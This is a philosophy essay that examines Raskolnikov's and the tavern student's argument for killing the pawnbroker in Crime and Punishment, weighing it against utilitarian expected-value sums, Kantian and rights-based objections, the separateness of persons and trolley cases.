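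Dostoevsky gives the old pawnbroker very little chance either. She talks almost entirely about roubles and copecks, and the narrator compares her neck to a hen's leg and her plait to a rat's tail. We glimpse another side of her only while Raskolnikov is robbing her. Her bedroom has a shrine of holy images, and she wears two crosses, one cypress and one copper, on the string with her purse. He throws the crosses onto her body. When he confesses to Sonya, she offers him a cypress cross and says she will wear a copper one that belonged to Lizaveta. Bird argues that, for Ivanov, the reader also affirms the characters' existence by living through their suffering. In this novel the reader does that mostly for Raskolnikov and hardly at all for the old woman.

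A utilitarian can accept much of what Bakhtin says. Estimating how much a person would lose by dying doesn't require a final verdict on her, and the estimate can include the chance that she will change. Bakhtin's point does rule out the student's certainty that the pawnbroker's life is worthless. It also makes the student's promises about the hundred people he wants to help with her money less reliable, since they are as unpredictable as she is, and some of them may be no better off for having it.

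## Does the sum fail by utilitarian standards?

A utilitarian can condemn Raskolnikov for getting the sum wrong without agreeing with Sonya that nobody may judge who is to live. On this view, the money could not have rescued a hundred people, he was unlikely to get it or to spend it on them, and he left out most of the harm. A reader can check much of this against the novel.

### The ledger

The student in Crime and Punishment says the pawnbroker can hand over "five thousand roubles at a time" (Part I, chapter 6). Raskolnikov hoped for three thousand and took 317 roubles and 60 copecks, which he never spent. By the time the police lifted the stone he had hidden the money under, damp had damaged some of the most valuable notes. Divided among a hundred people, the money would have come to a little over three roubles each, less than the four he had asked for his father's watch.

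Raskolnikov left behind far more than he took. In Part II, chapter 5, Razumihin reports that the police found fifteen hundred roubles, besides notes, in the top drawer of the pawnbroker's chest. Two days before the murder, Raskolnikov had listened to her unlock it and guessed correctly, "It must be the top drawer" (Part I, chapter 1). When he robbed her, he gave up on the chest and went to the trunk under her bed.

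If he had emptied the drawer too, he would have had 1,817 roubles and 60 copecks, not counting the notes, whose value nobody gives. When Katerina Ivanovna dies, Svidrigailov finds places for her three children and settles 1,500 roubles on each (Part V, chapter 5). At that rate, the purse and the drawer together would have provided for one child, and the student's five thousand roubles for three.

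Smaller sums could also do good. Sonya brought home thirty roubles the first time she sold herself (Part I, chapter 2), so the money in the purse alone could have kept ten women from doing the same, at least for a while. But nobody in the novel worked out how the money would save a hundred people.

It helps to separate the actual results of Raskolnikov's crime from the results he had reason to expect. Most utilitarians give more weight to the expected results, and Dostoevsky could arrange the actual ones as he liked.

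| What happened | Could Raskolnikov have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| He took about a tenth of what he hoped for and never used it | Partly. He was relying on gossip about her wealth |
| He missed the 1,500 roubles | Yes, as a risk. His own article said that illness accompanies crime |
| He killed Lizaveta | Yes, as a risk. He knew when she would go out but not when she would return |
| The police arrested Nikolay, an innocent painter, who tried to hang himself and later confessed | He could have foreseen a wrongful arrest, but hardly a false confession |
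| His mother fell ill and died | He could have foreseen her grief if the police caught him, but not how it would end |
| He went to prison for eight years | Yes |
| Svidrigailov paid for the Marmeladov children | No, but he could have looked for money that did not require a murder |

Raskolnikov had convinced himself that he would stay clear-headed because what he planned was "not a crime" (Part I, chapter 6). He then left the outer door open, and Lizaveta walked in. He also dropped a pair of earrings while hiding in the empty flat, and the police suspected Nikolay because he found them and tried to pawn them. A killer who intends never to be caught has to allow for the risk that an innocent person will be suspected, because the police will go on looking for somebody.

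The killing stopped the old woman from harming people, but Raskolnikov also killed Lizaveta, the main person it should have freed. The pawnbroker's customers lost a lender too. The student who argues that killing the old woman would be justified begins by calling her "first-rate", because "You can always get money from her" (Part I, chapter 6).

The murders also have some good results. Dunya marries Razumihin, whom she met because her brother was ill after the murders, and Raskolnikov himself begins to change in Siberia. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual results has to count both, but neither could have been a reason for killing anyone, since nobody could have predicted them.

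Svidrigailov also gives Sonya three thousand roubles, the sum Raskolnikov had hoped to steal, and the money pays for her journey to Siberia. Svidrigailov is rumoured to be responsible for his wife's death, but he says he is living on money she gave him a year earlier. If that is true, he helps the family without killing anyone for the money.

### How the odds shrink a hundred lives

The student speaks as though the hundred people were certain to benefit once the old woman was dead. A utilitarian who doesn't know the outcome has to multiply each benefit by its probability. The numbers in the following example are invented to show how the method works.

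Suppose that the money really could help a hundred people, and that each would gain five good years, for a total of 500. Four things have to go right. Suppose also that their chances, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone right, are as follows:

- 40% that the killer finds enough money
- 50% that the police don't catch him before he spends it
- 30% that he spends it on strangers, and not on himself or his family
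- 50% that it does them lasting good

The chance that all four go right is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03.

The expected number of people falls from 100 to three, and the expected number of years from 500 to 15. Even a much more confident person, who puts each of the four chances at 70%, gets an expected number of only 24 people.

The costs don't shrink in this way, because the pawnbroker dies whether or not anybody benefits. She is sixty, so suppose that she loses 8 good years. Add a 10% chance that a witness with 30 years left also dies (3 years), a 50% chance that the killer spends 8 years in prison (4 years), and a 10% chance that an innocent man does (0.8 years). Then suppose that the murder frightens 2,000 people in the neighbourhood, and that each loses the equivalent of one good day (about 5.5 years). The total cost is

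8 + 3 + 4 + 0.8 + 5.5 = 21.3 years.

The killing therefore does more harm than good, by about 6 years. If we had ignored the odds and counted only the old woman's death as a harm, the result would have been a net gain of 492 years.

But the result is easy to reverse, because it depends on the killer's own estimate of his character. If he puts the chance that he will spend the money on strangers at 60%, the expected benefit doubles to 30 years, and the killing comes out ahead by 8.7 years.

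A positive balance isn't enough, since utilitarianism requires the best available act. Suppose Raskolnikov could produce 10 good years by giving lessons and sharing his earnings with a poor family. That would be better than a balance of 8.7, and nobody would have to die. He had already done something similar. According to the epilogue, he spent his last penny as a student supporting a sick fellow student for six months, and he once rescued two small children from a fire.

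### Alarm and security

The frightened neighbours in the example come from Bentham. In chapter 12 of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he distinguishes the primary mischief of an act, which falls on the victim and those close to them, from the secondary mischief, which spreads through the community. The secondary mischief consists of "alarm", the fear people feel when they hear about a crime, and "danger", the increased chance that they will suffer one themselves. After a highway robbery, for example, travellers are afraid to use the road, and other people learn that robbery there can succeed.

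An unsolved murder can cause more alarm than a solved one, because the killer is still free. To avoid alarm altogether, the killer would have to hide the fact that there had been a murder, which Raskolnikov could not do because he killed with an axe.

Mill explains why utilitarians should give this fear so much weight. In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, he calls security "the most vital of all interests". Some people can do without goods that others need, but everyone needs security. If anyone stronger could take everything from us the next instant, nothing beyond the pleasure of the moment would be worth much to us. Korsgaard applies this passage to the novel in *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime*. By Mill's reasoning, whatever the student bought for his hundred young people would be worth less to them in a city where people killed for such purposes. Korsgaard also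 discusses Griffiths, who builds a Kantian argument on the same insecurity.

Korsgaard also quotes Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism who agrees with Mill on this point. Williams observes that most people need help only some of the time, but "all the time they need not to be killed". This is a good reason for a society to protect people from murder more strictly than it guarantees them help.

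However, Raskolnikov made Petersburg only slightly more dangerous, since it already had murderers. Mill shows that letting people kill anyone they considered harmful would be disastrous, which justifies a law against murder and severe penalties for breaking it. But a utilitarian judging a single murder can count only the difference that murder makes. If the expected good is large enough, it will outweigh a small loss of security.

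### Rules for people who calculate badly

R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism, set out in *Moral Thinking* (1981), gives a better reason to obey the rule in a particular case. Hare thinks people should normally follow firm rules and calculate only in special conditions, because they calculate badly. He imagines an "archangel", who knows every consequence, has no bias and can safely work out the best act each time, and a "prole", who cannot reason this way at all and has to rely on habits and principles learned from others. Real people are partly like each. They can choose good rules by thinking carefully and impartially, but in a crisis they usually lack the time, the facts and the impartiality to judge whether to break one.

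Hare would want people to have a deep aversion to murder that persists even when they think they have found an exception. Some of them will then refuse to kill in a rare case where killing would have been best. But people without this aversion would kill much more often when it was not best, because people easily mistake what they want for what would do the most good.

Raskolnikov is far from an archangel. In the opening chapter, he has hardly eaten for two days, his ideas are "in a tangle", and he worries that his conspicuous hat could give him away. "Trifles, trifles are what matter!" he tells himself. Yet he goes ahead with much larger questions unsettled, and he can keep believing in the plan only because he has not thought it through. The narrator says that if he had been able to settle every last detail, he would apparently have given it up as absurd and monstrous (Part I, chapter 6).

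J. J. C. Smart distrusted arguments of Hare's kind if they led people to follow a rule for its own sake. His half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) defends act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences. Smart asks why anyone who cares about human happiness would keep to a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. He calls this "rule worship". He says it is no answer that the rule usually works, or that it would be better for everybody to follow it than for nobody to.

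Hare can reply that people hardly ever know that breaking a rule would do more good, and that they often feel sure when they are wrong. This is enough to condemn Raskolnikov, but not someone who does know.

### What the choice shows about the killer

Richard Yetter Chappell also thinks that most supposed counterexamples to utilitarianism describe reckless people. In a typical one, a doctor secretly kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. In *Counterexamples to Consequentialism* (2012), Chappell replies that such acts are normally disastrous, and that the doctor was almost certainly not justified in expecting this one to be different. If it turns out well, the doctor was lucky, and a utilitarian can still criticise him for taking the risk.

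In the comments, a reader objects that patients trust doctors partly because they believe it is always wrong to kill one person for another's benefit. Utilitarians think this belief is false, so the reader asks why they should want to protect the trust that depends on it. Chappell answers that the aim is to make people well off, not to make them agree with utilitarianism, and that people would avoid a hospital that might take their organs without warning. The same reply works for Bentham's alarm, because an old woman with savings would fear the student in the tavern whether or not she held a moral theory.

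Chappell then considers a case from the philosopher Eduardo Rivera-López that is meant to avoid these replies. Suppose everybody knew that each execution deterred enough murderers to save 18 lives. A man could then kill an innocent person in a place where the courts were likely to execute him, and expect to save more lives than he had taken. Chappell doubts that this would be the best thing he could do, because anyone clever and committed enough to consider it could surely find a better way to help people.

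Chappell adds that it would be disturbing if the man preferred murder to ordinary philanthropy that did as much good or more. Most people who neglect distant strangers don't wish them harm. Someone who wants to kill when he could achieve the same end less harmfully shows malice and may deserve more blame than they do, even if he does more good.

This fits Raskolnikov well, because he knew of other ways to earn money and help people but chose murder. It fits the student less well, because he only talks about killing, though he says with some warmth that he could kill the old woman and never asks whether his hundred young people could get help elsewhere.

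These judgements are about the killer, though, and leave open whether the killing could be right. Chappell would endorse it if the doctor had perfectly reliable assurance that killing the patient would save the most lives and have no other bad effects. He finds this hard to accept at first, but less so once he has vividly imagined the lives of the five people who would otherwise die.

### The malicious grandfather

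All these replies depend on facts, and in *Is There a Credible Form of Utilitarianism?* (1968) Alan Donagan imagines a case in which the facts are different. Someone painlessly kills a malicious, old and unhappy grandfather, and nobody ever finds out. The old man's wretched life is over, and his children enjoy their inheritance and are free of his spite. The total might well be better than if he had lived, yet Donagan thinks nobody seriously doubts that the murder would be monstrous.

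The grandfather is very like Alyona Ivanovna, but killing him causes none of the harms that spoiled Raskolnikov's plan. There is no Lizaveta, no innocent man in prison and no frightened neighbourhood, and the family inherits the money legally. The killer also needs fewer beneficiaries than the student did, because the grandfather's own life is miserable. A utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter may have to count his death as a benefit to him, even if he wanted to live. One who counts the satisfaction of desires can give some weight to his wish to live, but enough relief for his family could still outweigh it.

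A utilitarian could say that no grandson could be so certain of all this, particularly one who stood to inherit. That is a good reason never to act on such a belief. But utilitarianism is supposed to explain what makes acts right, so it has to imply an answer even in this unlikely case.

Another reply is that people don't imagine the case as Donagan describes it. Rosenqvist argues in an Uppsala University dissertation that when we object to utilitarianism based on our intuitions, we sometimes carry out the wrong thought experiment without noticing. Readers may accept that nobody will find out and still picture a frightened old man and a policeman at the door. This could explain some of their horror, but probably not all of it, because a reader can understand that the murder does no further harm and still object that the grandfather did not agree to die.

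Kai Nielsen's *Against moral conservativism* (1972) challenges the absolute ban on killing the innocent with a case in which refusing to kill looks monstrous. A fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in the entrance. The rising tide will drown everyone except him unless they use their stick of dynamite, which would kill him. Nielsen thinks people ought to break the ban in such extreme cases. If he is right, critics can't reject utilitarianism simply because it conflicts with strong intuitions, since an absolute ban does too.

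Donagan answers in *The Theory of Morality* (1977) that the explorers might be allowed to use the dynamite, because everybody on a dangerous expedition would agree in advance to sacrifice one person if the alternative was to lose more. But he says they may not blast their way out if the explosion would kill two picnickers nearby, who had agreed to nothing. McConnell (1981), in *Moral Absolutism and the Problem of Hard Cases*, doubts that consent can justify the killing. We don't normally think that killing someone is permissible merely because he consented. Donagan himself rejects that justification in a case where a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor shoots one of them, even though all twenty beg the visitor to accept.

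Nielsen's case shows how hard it is to defend a ban on killing without exceptions, but not that a utilitarian is right about the grandfather. The explorers are about to die, while the grandfather's family would only be richer and more comfortable if he died. Someone could permit the dynamite because so many lives depend on it and still forbid the murder. The student's hundred young people fall in between, since some may be dying and many are only poor.

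Smart is willing to accept such conclusions without much help from special circumstances. He considers a sheriff whose only way to prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people is to frame an innocent man and have him executed. Smart reluctantly admits that a utilitarian could find himself in a situation where he ought to be unjust, though he hopes it will never arise. His main reason for accepting this is that any rule that ignores consequences must sometimes lead to avoidable misery. He thinks that someone who keeps to the rule in such a case has to answer a charge of heartlessness.

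That charge is powerful when hundreds will die in riots, but much weaker in the grandfather's case, where killing him might itself seem heartless. Smart also doesn't claim to prove his theory. He thinks ultimate moral principles express people's attitudes, and he appeals to readers who already care about everyone's happiness. He concedes that it is harder to argue persuasively against a restrained view that adds principles of justice to utilitarianism. So he can't show that a reader who cares about everyone's happiness and also refuses to kill the innocent is mistaken.

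### Killing in secret

Donagan's case depends on secrecy, and Henry Sidgwick had already accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. An open exception to a useful rule weakens the rule by example, and people who don't understand the reasons for it may copy it badly, but secrecy prevents both effects. Sidgwick thinks a community made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians would not need such secrecy, because any good reason for breaking a rule would apply to everyone in the same position, so they would change the rule openly. But he was writing for a society in which most people were not utilitarians. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret.

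Lycan (1987) jokes about this in *Consciousness*. He says he firmly believes in act-utilitarianism, but that the principle of utility forbids him from telling anyone so, "much less committing (detectable) murders in its name".

Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", likening it to the outlook of colonial officials who govern people by principles they don't disclose to them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if consequences determine what is right, publicity can change what is right by changing the consequences. They also distinguish doing an act from recommending or praising it. It may be best for people to go on disapproving of secret killings even if a particular one was right, because the disapproval prevents many others that would be wrong. This lets a utilitarian explain why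 the grandfather's murder would horrify us even if it were justified.

The explanation is consistent, but a critic of utilitarianism will think de Lazari-Radek and Singer concede the main point. Donagan objected that the murder is monstrous, and they can say only that it is useful for us to feel that it is monstrous.

The secrecy that prevents alarm also prevents anyone else from checking the killer's figures. Raskolnikov told nobody his plan. If he had, Razumihin could have told him that translating work was available, and almost anyone could have asked him which hundred people he meant. A utilitarian who takes Hare seriously should therefore trust a calculation less if the person making it has to hide it. This makes a justified secret murder extremely unlikely in practice, though still possible in principle.

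By Sidgwick's standard, the student did wrong before anyone died. He mentioned a woman's address in a tavern and then argued aloud for killing her, while a stranger listened at the next table.

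## If the sum came out right, would the killing still be wrong?

Suppose the killer's figures are right. The old woman loses 8 good years, a hundred people gain 5 each, the killing harms nobody else, and nothing else the killer could do would achieve as much. The total rises by 492 years, so a utilitarian has to call the killing right. A deontologist who still calls it wrong has to explain why.

Many such explanations go back to Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who thought that all moral duties follow from one principle, the categorical imperative. He stated it in several ways. In one version, people must act only on principles that they could will everyone to act on. In another, they must never treat a human being merely as a means, but always as an end in itself, someone whose value does not depend on being useful to others.

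The philosophers A. Phillips Griffiths and Bernard Williams applied Kant's ideas to the tavern scene in *Kant 2: moral conflict*, a teaching programme that opens with actors playing the scene. *Philosophy in the Open*, an Open University online archive, dates the programme to 24 May 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory, including Kant's. Coconote's *Moral Reasoning and Kantian Ethics in Dostoyevsky's Crime and Punishment* (2024), a set of machine-made notes on the discussion, records him stressing that Kant refuses to weigh lives for the greater good at all. Griffiths relied more on asking what would happen if everybody reasoned like the student.

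### If everybody did it

Kant's example of a principle that fails this test is the false promise. Someone borrows money by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. If everybody did this, nobody would believe such promises, so making one would no longer get anyone a loan.

The Kantian philosopher Korsgaard explains that murder is a harder case than a false promise. A false promise works only because people conventionally trust promises, but killing with an axe works whatever people believe. Even if everyone killed wicked old women to stop them doing harm, each killing would still achieve that.

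Griffiths answers that the killer's broader purpose is to make people happier. If everybody felt free to kill anyone they considered harmful, everybody would fear being next. People would not be happier, so the killer's principle would fail by its own standard.

This argument is very close to Mill's about security, but secrecy doesn't weaken it, because Griffiths asks what would happen if everyone acted on the principle. The grandson in Donagan's example may frighten nobody, but if grandsons generally did the same, no disagreeable old man could feel safe.

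But the answer depends on how one states the principle. The student could narrow it to killing people who have only days to live, who harm others, and whose money would otherwise help no one. If everybody followed that principle correctly, few people would have reason to be afraid, and the total might well go up. A Kantian can object that people would misapply it, but that is Hare's argument again, which depends on people making mistakes.

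Griffiths' test works better against Raskolnikov's own motive. He tells Sonya that he wanted to find out whether he was a louse like everybody else. If everybody killed for that reason, killing would no longer set anyone apart.

### The wrong to the old woman

Korsgaard thinks the worst wrong in a murder is the one done to the victim, and her main objection is that Griffiths has explained a different wrong. If the murder is wrong because the principle behind it would make everyone insecure, then the murderer wrongs everyone in Petersburg, and the old woman only as one of them. But he has done something to her that he hasn't done to her neighbours.

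She finds a better argument in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant says each person has an innate right to freedom. This includes a right against physical coercion, and so a right not to be killed. People are not free if they have no say in what others may do to their bodies. On this account, Raskolnikov violates a right that belongs to Alyona Ivanovna herself, and he would violate it even if nobody else ever heard of her death.

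The idea that nobody may treat a human being merely as a means also focuses on the victim. Griffiths says it emphasises the "unconditional, absolute value of the individual". Yet Korsgaard questions whether the student proposes to treat the old woman as a means.

Robbing her fits the description fairly well. She has spent years collecting money to pay for prayers for her soul, and the student wants to spend it on his own purposes, in effect using her as his collector. Korsgaard points out that although he complains about how the old woman treats her customers, he plans to give the money to the poor in general, not return it to the customers she overcharged.

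The student wants to kill the old woman to stop her doing harm, and he can do that without using her as a tool. Korsgaard compares this to a driver in a hurry running over a man standing in the road. The driver isn't using the man for anything, and would have been happier to find the road empty. The driver's fault is not treating the man as a reason to stop.

The same may be true even when he kills her for the money. In *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989), Warren Quinn distinguished between harming people to profit from their presence and harming them because they are in the way. A surgeon who kills a patient for his organs needs the patient to be there, but the student would prefer to find the flat empty and the money in the drawer. Quinn thought the first kind of harm was harder to justify, so a critic who relies only on the word "means" may have a weaker objection to the student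 than expected.

### Whose life it is

Korsgaard concludes that treating people as ends in themselves must involve more than not using them. She argues that people respond to different kinds of value in different ways. They try to preserve cultural treasures, enjoy fireworks and flowers while they last, and take care of small children and pets. She therefore rejects the idea that the absolute value of people requires preserving them at any cost.

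Korsgaard thinks that valuing people means respecting their choices and promoting their interests, rather than treating their value as a very large quantity that everyone must protect. This lets her avoid the problem with giving the old woman's life infinite value, which would forbid even tiny risks.

Korsgaard's essay centres on how this differs from utilitarianism. As she describes it, utilitarianism holds that states such as happiness and misery are good or bad in themselves, and that people matter because they can be in those states. It then makes no difference who is happy, and one can add up everybody's happiness. Korsgaard reverses the order, holding that people's happiness and pain matter only because the people do. She writes of these states, "They matter because they matter to you."

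People also have a right to decide what their own lives will be for. Putting the two ideas together, Korsgaard concludes that a life is valuable above all for the person living it. However much good someone could get from keeping the old woman as a slave, it would have no weight against her own choices about how to live. Korsgaard thinks the good that others might get from her death has no weight either. So in deciding whether to kill her, one shouldn't count the hundred beneficiaries' gains at all.

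This also explains what is wrong in Donagan's case. If the malicious grandfather's life is valuable above all to him, his family's relief gives them no reason to end it, and they don't get to decide that his misery makes it worthless.

Korsgaard then returns to the student's complaint that the old woman "doesn't know what she is living for". He may be not only insulting her but also claiming that her life has no value because it has none *for her*. If Korsgaard is right, that would be the one fact that mattered. She suggests that Dostoevsky may be showing us a young man "uncomfortably aware of what is wrong with his own argument". It isn't up to the student whether her life has value for her.

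That reading is attractive but generous, since the remark comes in the middle of a string of abuse. Coconote's notes on the 1972 discussion record a more modest view, that the student's later refusal to do the killing himself shows personal restraint and not a grasp of Kant's point. The complaint is also false by the student's own account, because he has just told the officer that her will leaves her whole fortune to pay for perpetual prayers, which shows that she knows what she wants.

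The obvious reply to Korsgaard is that the hundred young people are ends in themselves too. Her claim that their happiness matters because they matter doesn't rule out adding that happiness up. To rule it out, she has to rely on the other half of her account, that each person has authority over her own life.

On Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties, the killing would still be wrong. The duty not to murder is perfect, meaning that it forbids a specific act, while the duty to help others is imperfect and leaves people to decide how and how much to help. The hundred have a claim to other people's concern, but people may help them only by permissible means, which rules out killing the old woman. Kant would still let the state tax her money, since he thought it could tax the rich to support people who couldn't support themselves.

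Korsgaard's account is hardest to accept when the numbers are extreme. If other people's gains count for nothing against the old woman's claim to her life, they still count for nothing when a million people will otherwise die. Some deontologists accept this, and others think killing one person becomes permissible when enough lives are at stake. On either view, the prohibition would still apply to the killing the student describes, because most of the hundred people he wants to help are poor but not dying.

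### Rawls and the separateness of persons

The American philosopher John Rawls had raised a related objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the year before the programme. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. For example, someone who gives up 1 good year to a painful treatment and gets 10 more is 9 years better off. Rawls thought utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if everyone's gains and losses fell within a single life. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

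Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons. One person's loss is not made good by another person's gain, because no single person has both. In symbols, let *d*₀ be the change in the old woman's well-being if the student kills her, and let *d*₁ to *d*₁₀₀ be the changes for the hundred. Then

*d*₀ = −8, and *d*₁ = *d*₂ = … = *d*₁₀₀ = +5.

The utilitarian adds them up:

*d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*₁₀₀ = −8 + 500 = 492.

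Rawls can accept the addition and still deny that a positive total makes up for *d*₀. The total of 492 years combines a gain of 5 years for each of a hundred people with one woman's death, so no one person is 492 years better off. This is an objection to premise 5 of the tavern argument, which says that gains to some people can make up for losses to others.

Utilitarians accept that nobody compensates the old woman, but they reply that if she lives, nobody compensates the hundred either, and those hundred are as separate from one another as she is from them. Richard Yetter Chappell adds in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that a utilitarian can value each person's welfare as a distinct good. Letting one person die to save others is then regrettable even when it is right, because nothing replaces that person, whereas there is nothing to regret in spending one ten-rouble note instead of another.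 This answers the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers for happiness, but a utilitarian would still have to kill the old woman, even while regretting her death.

If it is a mistake to add up different people's losses, one alternative is to compare people one at a time and avoid the largest loss that any single person would suffer. If the student kills the old woman, she loses 8 years of life. If he doesn't, nobody loses more than 5. By this rule he must not kill her, whether the money would help a hundred people or a million.

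But the same rule applies to rescues. Suppose a firefighter can save either one person with 8 years left or a hundred people with 5 years left each. If he compares people one at a time, he should save the one, but hardly anybody believes he should. Some philosophers therefore defend limited aggregation, which adds gains together only when each is large enough to compare with the loss on the other side. Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) develops a view of this kind. On this view, no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death, although a large number of broken backs might.

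The table compares three methods and leaves out any special objection to killing. The threshold for limited aggregation, half the old woman's loss, is only an example.

| Gain to each of the hundred | Adding everything | Comparing one at a time | Adding only gains of 4 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kill (+92) | Don't kill (8 against 1) | Don't kill (the gains are too small) |
| 5 years | Kill (+492) | Don't kill (8 against 5) | Kill (+492) |
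| 40 years | Kill (+3,992) | Kill (8 against 40) | Kill (+3,992) |

In the bottom row, all three methods favour killing her. Comparing people one at a time would favour it even if only one young person gained 40 years. So the separateness of persons is a serious objection to the student's way of adding up benefits, but it can't by itself show that the murder is wrong. Someone who condemns the killing in every row is objecting to premise 7, that the act with the best total is right even when it means killing someone who has not consented.

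### Does the harm she does make her a fair target?

Even people who forbid killing the innocent usually allow killing in self-defence or in defence of someone else. The student calls the old woman harmful, so he might say that the prohibition doesn't protect her. But in this debate "innocent" means not posing a threat, so even a very unpleasant person can be innocent.

A person is liable to defensive force when, because of a threat they pose, using it against them would not wrong them. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a person is liable if they will violate someone's rights unless stopped, even through no fault of their own. Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), required the person to be morally responsible for the threat. The old woman is responsible for beating her sister, so this dispute matters less in her case than whether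 killing her is necessary to stop the harm and proportionate to it.

Suppose Raskolnikov had come up the stairs and found the pawnbroker strangling Lizaveta. If he could stop her only by killing her, most deontologists would not think he had wronged her by doing so.

The old pawnbroker bit Lizaveta so badly that she nearly lost a finger, but the attack was over by the time the student spoke. Killing the old woman afterwards could prevent only future injuries, and somebody could have prevented those by helping Lizaveta to leave. The old woman's loans are harsh, but they cost her customers only money, and nobody may kill a lender for charging seven percent interest a month.

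According to Coconote's notes, the 1972 discussion used similar tests to compare the student with people who use political violence. It considered how severe the oppression was, whether there were alternatives, and whether the violence was proportionate, and concluded that the student's case was weaker.

A more basic problem is that an appeal to self-defence can count only one of the two benefits in the formula for the tavern argument. It can count the harm to others that the pawnbroker's death would prevent (*h*), but not the gain to the people her money would help (*n* × *g*). She did not make the hundred young people poor. She merely fails to help them, like nearly everybody else in Petersburg with money to spare. If failing to help made a person liable to be killed, most of the city's merchants would be liable too.

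So other people may stop the pawnbroker from doing harm, using no more force than they need, but the harm she does doesn't entitle her killer to her money.

### How the case differs from a runaway trolley

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram whose driver can only steer from one track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man. A defender of the student may ask why, if it is right to kill one person to save five, it is wrong to kill one to help a hundred.

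Most people give a different answer in Thomson's Footbridge case, which Muñoz (2020) uses in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*. A trolley is heading for five workers, and you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a large man. The only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley. The numbers are the same as for Foot's driver, but pushing the man seems wrong.

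Muñoz points out that the trolley threatens the five workers before anyone acts, while the man on the bridge was in no danger until you arrived. You would therefore let the five die by doing nothing, but kill the man by pushing him. Foot's driver also kills someone, but is already at the controls of the tram that threatens everyone on the tracks, and can only choose where it goes.

The pawnbroker is in the position of the man on the bridge in the trolley problem. Poverty already threatened the hundred people her money was supposed to save, but nothing comparable threatened her, apart from old age, until Raskolnikov came to kill her. He created a new threat to her rather than diverting the one the hundred already faced.

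The tavern case also differs from Footbridge in two ways that make killing the old woman look slightly easier to defend. She has done a good deal of harm, while the large man has done none, and she is mainly an obstacle, while his body is the means of saving the five. But the five workers will certainly die without help, whereas most of the hundred will live on in poverty. Someone who would push the man off the bridge might therefore still spare the old woman, and someone who refuses to push him has no reason to approve of killing her.

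### One killing to prevent several

Consequentialists have a strong reply. If killing an innocent person is so terrible, they say, people should want as few such killings as possible. They object that deontologists, who forbid a killing even when it would prevent five others, seem to care more about avoiding guilt than about the victims.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished treating rights as a goal, to be served by minimising violations, from treating them as limits on what one may do in pursuit of any goal. Korsgaard's account explains why somebody might treat them as limits. If the old woman's life isn't available for other people's purposes, it isn't available for preventing murders either. The five other victims have the same right she has, and the people planning to kill them are the ones who would violate it.

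Williams gave a different answer in 1973, in the book he wrote with Smart. His best-known example is the case of the captain and the twenty captives, which Donagan also discussed. Williams complained that a utilitarian counts only the number of deaths, so it makes no difference that the visitor, Jim, would himself be killing one of the captives. He thought this left out something essential about being a person who acts, but he also thought that Jim should probably shoot.

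Someone could agree with him about Jim and still condemn the student. The captive Jim shoots would have died with the others a few minutes later, so he loses almost nothing, while the old woman loses everything she has left. Since Jim's shot leaves nobody much worse off than they would otherwise have been, the separateness of persons gives little ground for objecting to it.

### Can a consequentialist count the killing itself?

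Some consequentialists agree that murder is wrong even when it saves lives, and try to account for this by including the killing in the sum as something bad in itself. Philosophers call this "consequentializing" the prohibition. It depends on distinguishing the narrow outcome of an act, which is what results from it, from the broad outcome, which also includes the act itself.

Let *m* be the badness of the murder as such, on top of the years the victim loses. Killing the old woman then has the better outcome only if

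*n* × *g* > ℓ + *m*.

Suppose the sum counts murder itself as a loss of *m* years, in addition to the years the victim loses. If a hundred people gain 5 years each and the old woman loses 8, the killing is wrong as long as *m* is more than 492. With a thousand people, *m* would have to be more than 4,992. For any fixed *m*, a large enough crowd would make the killing right. Making *m* infinite doesn't help, because five murders would then be no worse than one.

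Other versions of Footbridge cause further trouble. Muñoz describes two of them, with the changes that a consequentialist would have to make.

| Case | What pushing the man achieves | What must be bad for pushing to come out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The trolley ran away by accident | One person dies instead of five | The act of killing itself |
| A villain started the trolley | One murder instead of five | The killing *you* do, more than killings by others |
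| You started the trolley | You commit one murder instead of five | The killing you would do *now*, more than those you have already set in motion |

The last case can be transferred to the novel by supposing that Raskolnikov has already poisoned five people and can pay for the antidote only by killing the old woman for her money. If he kills her, he will have murdered one person instead of five, but he still seems to have no right to do it. A consequentialist who wants to say so must give the same murder a different badness for different people and at different times, which is very different from Bentham's impartial total.

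Muñoz thinks the project fails earlier, in the simple case. He argues that people are consequentialists because of one compelling idea, that it can't be wrong to bring about the best outcome. But the idea is compelling only if we assume that acting is just producing an outcome. On that assumption, only a bad outcome could make an act wrong.

To show that the idea depends on this assumption, Muñoz considers belief. If a despot offers you a fortune for believing that 2 + 2 = 5, believing it might have excellent results, but those results are no reason to think it true. Beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, so good results are the wrong kind of reason for them. Some reasons for action may also depend on facts that are already settled. For example, having made a promise is a reason to keep it, whatever the results. Muñoz calls these "responsive" reasons. Another person's right not to be killed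 is one of them, and Alyona Ivanovna already had that right when Raskolnikov rang her bell.

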